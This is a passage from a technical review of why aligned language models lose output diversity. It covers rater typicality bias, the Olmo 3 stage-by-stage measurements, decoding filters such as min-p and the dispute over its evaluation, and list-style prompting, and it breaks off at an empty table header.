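
GX-Chen and colleagues say that the strength of the penalty matters far more here than its direction, but direction still makes some difference. At β = 0.1, the four less popular jokes together keep 11% of the probability under the forward penalty and only 1% under the reverse one.

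*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the reverse KL worked better when training a small model on maths, probably because the forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. That extra entropy could be an advantage when writing jokes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL that might prevent the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues would rather alter the rewards so that the target itself becomes diverse.

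### Raters who like the familiar

So far the rewards have been given. In preference optimization they come from human or model judgments, and those judgments may themselves favour common answers. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, calls this typicality bias. (The title refers to the prompting method that the paper proposes as a remedy.) It draws on findings from psychology that people like things they have seen before, and that they take text which is easy to process to be truer and better. The paper models the reward as

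r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here r_true is the real merit of the answer. The base model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to it. Substituting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their old probabilities to the power γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the change is built into the model. With typicality bias, equally good answers therefore no longer keep their old odds, as they did in the earlier result, and training favors the more common ones.

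Suppose the five coffee jokes are equally funny, each has only one wording, and γ = 3, as when α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them raises the first joke from 40% to 75%. The second falls from 25% to 18%, and the fifth from 8% to 0.6%. The effective number of jokes drops from 4.3 to about 2.1.

To estimate α, the paper uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, it tests whether the response that is more probable under a base model also gets the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, a response one standard deviation more typical than average was about 17 to 19 percentage points more likely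 to get the higher helpfulness rating than one that was a standard deviation less typical. A larger set of 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, gave lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

A preference for probable text in these data seems well established. It is less clear that this preference is a bias, because equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized response is probably both more likely under a base model and more helpful than a muddled one that makes the same correct points. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a preference for good writing. Jokes are even harder to test, since correctness hardly captures what makes a joke good.

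### Per token or per answer?

There is a further problem with putting the measured α into the formula. The regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The whole-answer figure is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, L. If raters really respond to the average, then for answers of equal length the exponent becomes

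γ = 1 + α/(βL)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 without the correction, and the first coffee joke would have 96% of the probability. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the corrected γ is about 1.3, so the first joke's probability rises only from 40% to 46%, and the effective number falls from 4.3 to 3.9. For a 300-token reply, γ is 1.02, which is almost no sharpening. The full 6.7 applies only to one-token answers, such as the name of a state, and extrapolating that far from ratings of longer responses would be risky.

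The argument would hold for long answers if the penalty were much weaker. With β = 0.001 and 300 tokens, γ rises back to 2.9. But at that setting, even a difference of 0.01 in true merit would multiply the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Typicality would then determine the choice only between answers of almost equal merit, and small differences in the reward would cause most of the narrowing.

The HelpSteer test supports the claim that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to explain why aligned models tell similar stories. The bias could be stronger than the regression suggests if raters respond to features such as a familiar plot, which an average over tokens would largely miss.

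### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Supervised fine-tuning can cause the largest loss of diversity, but none of these explanations covers it, because it involves neither rewards nor raters' choices between answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (April 2026), measures diversity after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured the average dissimilarity of the answers' embeddings.

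Olmo 3 has two main lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through all three stages of post-training. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
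| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The two lines used different fine-tuning data. Think's examples, about 2.3 million of them, came from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example responses as probable as possible, which means minimizing a forward KL divergence from the examples to the model. This is the "mass-covering" direction, but it covers the distribution of the examples. Lambert explains that as the model stretches to fit the new data, it can lose probability from what it learned before. If two similar teachers wrote all the examples, a model that fits them closely will answer like those two teachers.

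The Instruct figure of −38 is relative to the base model, but the developers began Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then, and the new examples raised it to 62%. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

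Preference optimization had little diversity left to remove in the Think line. In Instruct, it removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%). One would expect this from the objective and possibly from typicality bias. That bias need not be human, though, because GPT models made at least some of the judgments in Instruct's preference data.

Olmo 3's "RL-Zero" models, which skip the first two stages, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because the models also improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they solved 50 to 61% on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were no better than the base model's, and a method that barely changes how a model writes stories will also preserve their variety. Reinforcement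 learning could narrow answers a good deal where it had more effect. On GSM8K, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

The Olmo 3 developers used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning, so the results can't confirm or refute the analysis of π* for that stage. They do show that the penalized objective alone can't fully explain the narrowing, since most of Think's loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning or preference optimization began.

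Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing in Think's answers comes from the trained weights, not from the reasoning format. When they forced the Think models to skip the written reasoning, accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but the diversity of the final answers hardly changed. For stories, it rose a little.

The narrowing affected content more than wording. For short stories, embedding dissimilarity fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in both finished models, while Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

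Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise developers to collect examples from more than two teachers, but they haven't tested this on its own. Instruct's examples also lacked the reasoning traces and included function calls, so the number of teachers wasn't the only difference. Despite its wider range of examples, Instruct finished slightly less diverse than Think.

### Lost errors and lost answers

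Some of the variety in a base model's answers often comes from mistakes. If a model makes seven different mistakes across 16 attempts at a maths problem and later learns to solve it every time, its measured diversity will fall even though the model has improved. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones.

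Suppose the dissimilarity of all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 during training, and that of the correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08. The total loss is 0.20 and the loss among correct answers is 0.12. By this method, 60% of the loss is genuine narrowing, and the other 40% comes from the removal of errors. The actual shares differed widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
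|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The claim that alignment only removes bad answers is nearly right for HumanEval but mostly wrong for IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy the same instruction. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's answers were correct, and these had an effective number of 1.7. The finished models got about 15 in 16 right, with an effective number of 1.3 to 1.6. Even the base model had few distinct ways of solving a school maths problem, at least as measured by embeddings.

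Embeddings can miss real differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared code structure instead, Think's correct HumanEval solutions looked rather uniform, so the figure of under 10% may be too low. The same split can't be made for jokes or moral questions, because no program can check which answers are correct. We can tell that variety fell for these, but not what share of the lost answers was worth keeping.

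### Fewer branches from the first word

Measurements on whole answers don't show at what point in an answer the options disappear. For this, Yang and colleagues use the branching factor, their name for the effective number of next steps per token. For answers of N tokens it is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers. A tree that splits into B equally likely branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, which is exactly exp(H), the effective number of answers. Small changes in B therefore have large effects. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 3 gives about 3.5 billion possible texts, and one of 1.2 gives about 38. Many of these texts would say the same thing in different words, so the branching factor mixes lexical diversity with output diversity.

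Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with and without alignment. They report that alignment lowers the branching factor by a factor of two to five over whole answers. The drop can be much larger at the very beginning, from 12 to 1.2, where the first few words can commit a model to one joke or one style of reply. In most cases the branching factor then declines further as the text goes on, even in base models. Yang and colleagues attribute this later decline mainly to the growing text itself, since each new token depends on everything before it. Inserting unexpected text raises the branching factor again.

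They also gave base models the first few words of a reply in the style of an aligned model, such as "Sure". The branching factor quickly fell without any retraining. They therefore suggest that alignment mostly steers a model towards narrow paths that pre-training had already laid down. The experiment shows that such paths exist in the base model, but alignment may still add something of its own. The results for Olmo 3 suggest that the choice of examples also affects how narrow the paths become.

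### The chat template

In this comparison, the aligned models received each prompt inside a chat template and the base models did not. A chat template is a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Because fine-tuning examples usually use the same template, it can act as a cue to write like an assistant. Some of the fall in the branching factor may therefore be due to the template.

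In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how the chat template affects diversity in open-ended tasks such as completing stories. Among other formats, they compared the full template with a fake one, which kept the layout but used meaningless tokens in place of the special ones, and with a minimal dialogue that used only the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Diversity depended mainly on whether such structural tokens were present, and minimal formatting gave the most varied answers. With the full template, answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. However, some of the tests measured how much news articles varied in length and number of sentences, which is a poor measure of whether they told different stories.

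This is compatible with the finding that Olmo 3's narrowing is in the weights, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the model's reasoning, not the chat template. The weights can contain a narrow way of answering that the template triggers, much as the word "Sure" does in a base model. Dropping the template can also make a model worse at some tasks. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned models with different formats, using the same format in training and in use was crucial for maths problems and for following precise instructions, but made little difference on tests of factual knowledge.

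## How much diversity can a decoding rule recover?

A decoding rule picks each next token from the model's probabilities. An aligned model usually still assigns a small probability to many unusual answers, so a different decoding rule might recover some of them. Changing the rule requires no retraining and almost no extra computation, although providers of commercial models often don't let users change the settings.

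Raising the temperature is the simplest way to increase diversity, but it also makes tokens that lead to nonsense more likely. Developers therefore usually add a filter, commonly top-k, top-p or min-p, that discards unlikely tokens before each draw.

### Three filters

Each filter ranks the tokens by probability and keeps a set S from the top of the ranking. It sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

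p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{w in S} p(w), for every token v in S

Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, for example the top 50. That number stays the same whether one token has nearly all the probability or hundreds are good options.

Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the shortest list S of top-ranked tokens whose total probability Σ p(v) is at least a threshold P, often 0.9 or 0.95. If P is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.95, S contains only that token, but S may contain hundreds of tokens if the probabilities are spread out.

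Min-p compares each token with the most likely one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced it with the rule

S = all tokens v with p(v) ≥ b × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token and b is a base threshold, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. With b = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.045 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.005 when it has 0.1. The filter is therefore stricter when the model is more confident.

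### Temperature first or filter first?

Suppose there are eleven valid next tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and the other ten 0.005 each. It spreads the remaining 0.05 over 5,000 invalid tokens, at 0.00001 each. At temperature 1 with no filter, the model picks an invalid token one time in twenty. An answer with twenty such steps would contain no invalid tokens only 36% of the time, so filters can be useful even at ordinary temperatures.

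At T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales. Each invalid token still has a probability of only about 0.0002, but there are 5,000 of them, and together they now account for about 90% of the total.

| Procedure | Top token | Ten other valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no filter | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| T = 2, no filter | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| T = 2, then top-k with k = 50 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
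| T = 2, then top-p with P = 0.9 | 6% | 4% | 89% |
| T = 2, then min-p with b = 0.05 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Top-p with P = 0.9, then T = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p with b = 0.05, then T = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Top-k keeps 39 invalid tokens. Setting k to 11 would keep exactly the valid tokens here, but the right number changes from one step to the next. After the temperature change, top-p keeps about 4,450 invalid tokens because it has to collect 90% of the probability, most of which now belongs to invalid tokens. Min-p removes all 5,000 invalid tokens, since each is only 0.3% as likely as the top token. The effective number of valid tokens rises from 1.4 at temperature 1 to 5.3, out of a possible 11.

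If the filter is applied before the temperature, it uses the original probabilities. Min-p's cutoff is then 0.045, which removes the ten tokens at 0.005, and changing the temperature afterwards cannot restore them. The order doesn't affect top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. For min-p, applying the temperature first and then a threshold of b has the same effect as filtering first with a threshold of b^T, which is 0.0025 when b = 0.05 and T = 2.

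This also means min-p admits more tokens as the temperature rises. In the example, it excludes all invalid tokens up to a temperature of about 3.8, where the effective number of valid tokens reaches 9.5. At T = 4, all 5,000 invalid tokens pass the threshold and together receive 99% of the probability.

### When good and bad tokens mix

Min-p does so well in this example because every valid token is more likely than every invalid one. Suppose instead that five of the ten minor valid tokens have a probability of 0.000005, half that of an invalid token, and the difference goes to the top token. A cutoff that removes the invalid tokens then keeps only six of the eleven valid ones, and a cutoff low enough to keep all eleven also keeps the 5,000 invalid ones. No filter that works by rank can separate the valid tokens from the invalid ones in this case.

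Banayeeanzade and colleagues found such mixtures in real models. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with "In", and they tried possible next tokens from far down the ranking and scored each resulting story from 1 to 10. The table lists the eleven examples they published. The last two columns show what would happen if these tokens were the whole vocabulary and a filter cut the ranking just below each row. A token counts as valid if its story scored 10 and invalid if it scored 8 or less.

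| Rank | Story begins | Score | Kept tokens that are valid | Valid tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 | 100% | 17% |
| 43 | Inedible | 8 | 50% | 17% |
| 201 | In Obsidian | 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 208 | Ineeded | 7 | 50% | 33% |
| 507 | Inebriated | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 508 | In, then a word in Chinese characters | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station | 10 | 57% | 67% |
| 23,606 | In gone | 7 | 50% | 67% |
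| 35,007 | In Darth | 10 | 56% | 83% |
| 42,101 | In, then an asterisk | 8 | 50% | 83% |
| 42,273 | In cartoons | 10 | 55% | 100% |

These are selected examples, so the percentages don't measure how common valid tokens are. But the examples show that a good opening can be more than 40,000 places down the ranking, below many bad ones. The filter's precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall is the share of valid continuations it leaves reachable.

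Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model order-calibrated if it ranks every valid token at least as high as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that token can lead to, as in the earlier example of the US states. Shape calibration is the stricter condition. In the worked example with unmixed tokens, the ranking is perfect but the shape isn't, because the top token has 90% of the probability when an even spread would give it 9%. (This assumes that each of the eleven leads to equally many answers.)

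Banayeeanzade and colleagues judged whether a token was valid by forcing the model to use it and then completing the answer with the most likely token at each step. Another language model scored the completed answer for grammar, sense and overall quality, with a threshold of 9. The results were nearly the same when they instead completed each answer ten times by random sampling.

The judge was told to be "nitpicky" and counted a missing space or a stray foreign word as an error, so many "invalid" answers are readable stories with a small flaw. The judge also disagreed with human labels on about 19% of 100 test answers. Random errors of this kind would make even a perfectly ordered ranking look somewhat mixed, so the measurements probably exaggerate the problem.

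Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, recall remained low when the filter had to keep precision at 0.8, and it didn't rise steadily with size. Each result came from three random positions and prompts, too few to compare particular models reliably.

### Small losses at every step

A filter that removes a moderate share of the valid options at each step can remove nearly all of the valid answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and at each one a cutoff must discard half of the valid continuations to reach 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the continuations it keeps are valid. If 80% of finished answers must be valid, precision can fall below 90% at no more than two steps, because three such steps would leave less than 73% of answers valid (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). At the other eight steps, the filter discards half of the remaining valid answers, so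 at most 1/2⁸ of them, or 0.4%, stay reachable.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this. If m steps have such a trade-off, and finished answers must be valid with probability 1 − δ, then

recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ))/η))

whenever the bracket is positive. Here η is the loss of precision that a step can have before the trade-off eases, and ρ is the least loss of recall below that point, both on a logarithmic scale. In the example, η = ln(1/0.9) and ρ = ln 2. The bound covers every filter that keeps a top section of the ranking, including one that chooses a new cutoff at each step.

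The proof assumes that the software draws evenly from the kept tokens. Real models draw mostly from the top of the ranking, so a long invalid tail does less harm than the theorem implies. This advantage shrinks at the higher temperatures that bring out rare valid tokens. How many steps in an ordinary answer have the trade-off is also uncertain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues followed at most three consecutive tokens. The trade-off worsened with each token, but many later tokens only finish a word or a set phrase, so little can be lost at those steps.

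Temperature has a similar limit even if the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose two tokens are valid at every step, and each token in the ranking is ten times as likely as the next, so the probabilities run 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. A ten-step answer is then valid about 90% of the time. There are 1,024 valid answers, but their effective number is only 21. Raising the temperature to 3.3 makes each token only twice as likely as the next. The effective number rises to about 580, but the share of answers that are valid falls to about 6%.

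Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a filter that keeps exactly as many tokens as there are valid ones. They used tasks where the valid answers are known, which also avoids the errors of a judge. Their "oracle" filter was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, the oracle reached full validity and full diversity, while top-k, top-p and min-p did not. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, but the ordinary filters had no way to determine where the valid tokens ended.

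The oracle also came close to the ideal in many tests with random digits, but it fell short when the sum of the digits was limited. This is good evidence of a real ordering problem, because a computer can check a sum exactly.

### The same validity, different filters

For open-ended prompts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and thresholds for each filter and reported the most varied results from settings that kept validity at 0.8 or above. They compared these with a different oracle, which drew the first two tokens of each answer only from those the judge had labelled valid, then let the model continue normally.

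| Procedure | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for two tokens | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| No filter | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

Embedding diversity is one minus the mean embedding similarity. Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words the answers share, so it mainly reflects lexical diversity. The only quality control is the requirement that answers be valid, so the results don't show whether the more varied valid answers were better or worse than the less varied ones.

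By this measure, the best filter, top-k, raised diversity from 0.25 to 0.33, and an oracle that chose just the first two tokens from a list of valid ones raised it to 0.40. Top-k may not be the best filter in general, because the variation around each average is much larger than the differences between filters, and its best result was picked from six threshold settings, compared with four for min-p. The oracle is impractical because a judge had to check a very large number of tokens in advance, but its result shows that filters miss valid options that would lead to noticeably different answers. Better decoding could exceed the oracle's result, since the oracle affects only the first two tokens.

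### Did readers prefer min-p?

These results are much less favourable to min-p than those in the paper that introduced it. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the organisers chose it for an oral presentation.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support those claims. Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post of the same title that the project began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the sampling methods were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

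The original human study used stories that Llama 3 70B generated at three temperatures, with a strict and a lenient threshold for each filter. Participants rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and 54 people remained after attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the study had also collected ratings for stories sampled without any filter. These ratings made up a third of the data but were missing from the paper. The original analysis also pooled all settings, including a strict top-p threshold of P = 0.1, into one test. At that threshold, the filter keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.1, which makes the three stories almost identical. Their diversity scores were around 2 out of 10, which pulled down the average for top-p.

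Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the lenient settings separately, comparing min-p with top-p and with unfiltered sampling on quality and diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 tests at the usual 0.05 level. Running 12 tests carries a fair chance of a false positive, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only min-p's advantage in quality over unfiltered sampling at T = 3 remained significant. They also read the participants' comments and counted more people who preferred unfiltered sampling than who preferred min-p.

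In fairness to Nguyen and colleagues, min-p had the highest average in all six lenient comparisons. The correction is conservative, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the filters are equal. But some differences were tiny. At T = 1, min-p scored 8.02 for quality, compared with 7.96 for unfiltered sampling. All participants also read the same three stories for each setting, so a new sample of stories could easily reverse a small lead, even with more readers.

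Nguyen and colleagues responded with a revised paper, apparently their only formal reply, that includes the missing scores and a second human study. They explain that the software in the first study had applied the temperature after the filter, which weakens the filter's effect at high temperatures. The second study applied the temperature first and gave participants one full-length story per setting. The average quality scores were as follows.

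| Temperature | No filter (rated twice) | Top-p, 0.9 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 and 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 and 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 and 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

Min-p works better than the other decoding rules at high temperatures. With b = 0.1, it still produced readable stories at T = 3, where every other rule failed. It also failed with b = 0.05, which is what one would expect if the threshold had become low enough to let unlikely tokens back in, as in the worked example at T = 4.

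However, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's large leads come at settings where it scores lower than it does at others. At T = 1, unfiltered sampling scored almost as well as min-p did at its best setting. A high temperature would be worth a small loss of quality if it made the stories more varied, but the second study can't show whether it does, because participants rated "diversity" from a single story, and diversity across outputs can't be judged from one. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that one of these diversity scores, 7.80 for min-p at T = 2, should be 5.80 according to the published data. The revised paper still prints 7.80.

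### Benchmarks and tuning

The original benchmark results show the same resistance to high temperatures. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the small model Mistral 7B at T = 1.5 solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But it solved 39.4% when it always took the most likely token, so the high temperature roughly halved its accuracy even with min-p.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p at T = 3. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model's best score with any filter was 29.2%. These scores mostly measure whether the model could still produce a readable choice, and are weak evidence of whether it could reason at that temperature.

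Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on GSM8K. They tested nine models, in base and post-trained versions, at 31 temperatures and with six thresholds for each filter, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Because a method with more settings has more chances to get a lucky high score, they drew equal numbers of settings for each filter at random, took the best score from each group, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the tests with a different one, and min-p did better for 2 of 12 models.

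This settles whether min-p generally gives higher accuracy on such problems, at least for these models, but not whether it gives more variety at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had tested the latter on GSM8K with 20 settings each for min-p and top-p, using embeddings to measure the diversity of the correct answers, and found that min-p had the better trade-off between accuracy and diversity. That result comes from one small model, but the larger comparison doesn't contradict it because it measured only accuracy.

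A language model also judged creative writing, comparing each method with unfiltered sampling at T = 1. At its best setting, min-p won 56.5% of these comparisons (±3.7 points). Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as unfiltered sampling. One table in the original paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The two top-p scores were close, at 50.07% and 50.43%, and the revised paper reports the higher one.

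Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. The revised paper instead cites the popularity of large libraries that offer min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues object that most users of those libraries may never turn it on.

The evidence supports min-p as protection against nonsense at high temperatures, but nobody has convincingly shown that it combines quality and variety better than a well-tuned alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all these methods perform about equally given the same amount of tuning, but they say this needs more research. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature and leave it there. For those users, min-p could be the safer choice even if top-p can match it at some other temperature.

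### What the Hivemind test can show

In the min-p run from *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of the similarities were above 0.8, compared with 79% in the main experiment. If both figures are shares of queries, min-p reduced repetition but left most of it in place.

Jiang and colleagues also reported that 81% were above 0.7, but about half of all pairs with different ideas would pass that threshold too. The 0.8 figure is more informative, but it comes from a single filter, and the result doesn't show how many of the answers were still good.

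A failure of min-p is not evidence that other kinds of methods would fail. Min-p can redistribute probability only among tokens that the model already ranks highly after a given prompt. If a river metaphor has most of the probability, min-p can make a thief metaphor more common only by evening out the probabilities at the word where the two diverge. Changing the prompt, retraining the model or bringing in another model, by contrast, changes the probabilities themselves.

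### Cutoffs that don't move with temperature

Newer filters try to remove the dependence on temperature that makes top-p and min-p hard to set. One of them, top-nσ, works with logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. It keeps every token whose logit is close enough to the highest one:

logit(v) ≥ highest logit − n × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, and n is a setting. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, so it halves both σ and each token's distance from the highest logit. The rule therefore keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

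Ding, Li and colleagues argue in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) that top-nσ depends too much on statistics of the whole vocabulary. Most tokens are very unlikely, so changes among them can move σ, and with it the cutoff, even if the leading candidates stay the same. Their filter, min-k, instead sets the cutoff from the local shape of the distribution and is meant to keep truncation separate from temperature.

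Keeping the same set of tokens at every temperature can still lead to more errors at high temperatures. Top-k already keeps a fixed set, since it depends only on the ranking. In the worked example, k = 50 keeps the same 39 invalid tokens at every temperature, but their share of the probability grows from 0.04% at T = 1 to 7% at T = 2 and 38% at T = 4. A temperature-independent filter prevents the whole tail from suddenly returning, but it remains safe only if its cutoff is in the right place.

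If valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, no cutoff can separate them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore suggest that future decoding rules use a separate signal of whether a token can lead to a valid answer. They don't propose such a rule, and a naive version would take a lot of computation because, like their oracle, it would have to generate and judge a full answer for every candidate token.

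## How much can prompting and combining models recover?

A prompt changes the probabilities a model assigns to answers, so it can bring out answers that a decoding rule would leave far down the ranking. The simplest method is to ask for several answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

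### Five jokes with probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a prompt of this kind. The user writes "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the request. In the opening example of *Verbalized Sampling*, a plain request for a joke about coffee produced the same joke five times. The new prompt produced five different jokes, with stated probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07.

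A user who wants N answers in lists of k makes N/k separate calls, rounded up, and pools the results. Fifty jokes in lists of five take ten calls. Longer lists need fewer calls, but answer quality drops if k is too large. In one variant, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for five more in the same conversation, so the earlier answers stay in the model's context.

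Users can also get more unusual answers by asking only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.001. This requires only a prompt, so it can be used with commercial models that ignore temperature settings. The threshold can't be literal, because any exact wording of a story is far less likely than one in a thousand. It presumably works as a general request for unusual answers.

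The paper's explanation starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most likely reply. Such a model tells the same joke every time it is asked for one, but its most likely reply to a request for five is a list, and people seldom write lists that repeat a single joke. According to the paper, a plain request for a list produces an even selection of related items, while a request that also asks for probabilities produces something closer to the distribution the model learned in pre-training, before typicality bias and other pressures narrowed it.

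By the same reasoning, a fully collapsed model would write the same list on every call, so ten calls would produce fifty jokes, only five of them different. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran list prompts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. With the open model GPT-OSS 120B, this cut the diversity of chat answers by 37% for verbalized sampling and by 38% for plain lists. The variety within a list survived, but repeating the call added little, so list prompts still depend on random token choices for any variety between lists.

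*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting, raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The tests covered models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and more capable models gained more. The paper also reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

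### Do the stated probabilities matter?

A comparison with direct prompting can't show that the probabilities cause the gain, because the prompt that requests them also asks for a list. If variety is the only goal, sampling according to the probabilities may even be worse than using the whole list. Five random draws from the earlier distribution of coffee jokes, in which the favourite has a probability of 0.40, would contain about three different jokes on average, compared with five in a list without repeats.

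The probabilities could help someone who wants common answers to come up more often than rare ones, but the model writes them as text, and they may not match how it behaves. In the paper's example for US states, the list gives California a probability of 0.25, which matches neither an even spread nor the 0.87 that GPT-4 gave it when asked directly. Geng and colleagues discard the numbers and count every answer equally. This makes little difference for the paper's five coffee jokes, since drawing in proportion to the stated probabilities would give an effective number of 4.8 instead of 5.

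Asking for probabilities could still help indirectly if it made the model think of rarer answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this by adding the request to a prompt that already asked for all possible answers. They scored the results by diversity coverage:

coverage = Σ quality(a) / (10 × B)

The sum runs over the different answers, B is the number of answers drawn, and 10 is the highest possible quality. If ten answers were eight rivers, a thief and a weaver, each with a quality of 8, the score would be (3 × 8)/(10 × 10), or 24%. Unlike the utility score in NoveltyBench, coverage doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

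The table shows coverage after 50 answers to each of 92 NoveltyBench prompts. The denominator in this test seems to be fixed at 200 perfect answers, so 50 answers can score at most 25%.

| Model | Position of the instruction | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
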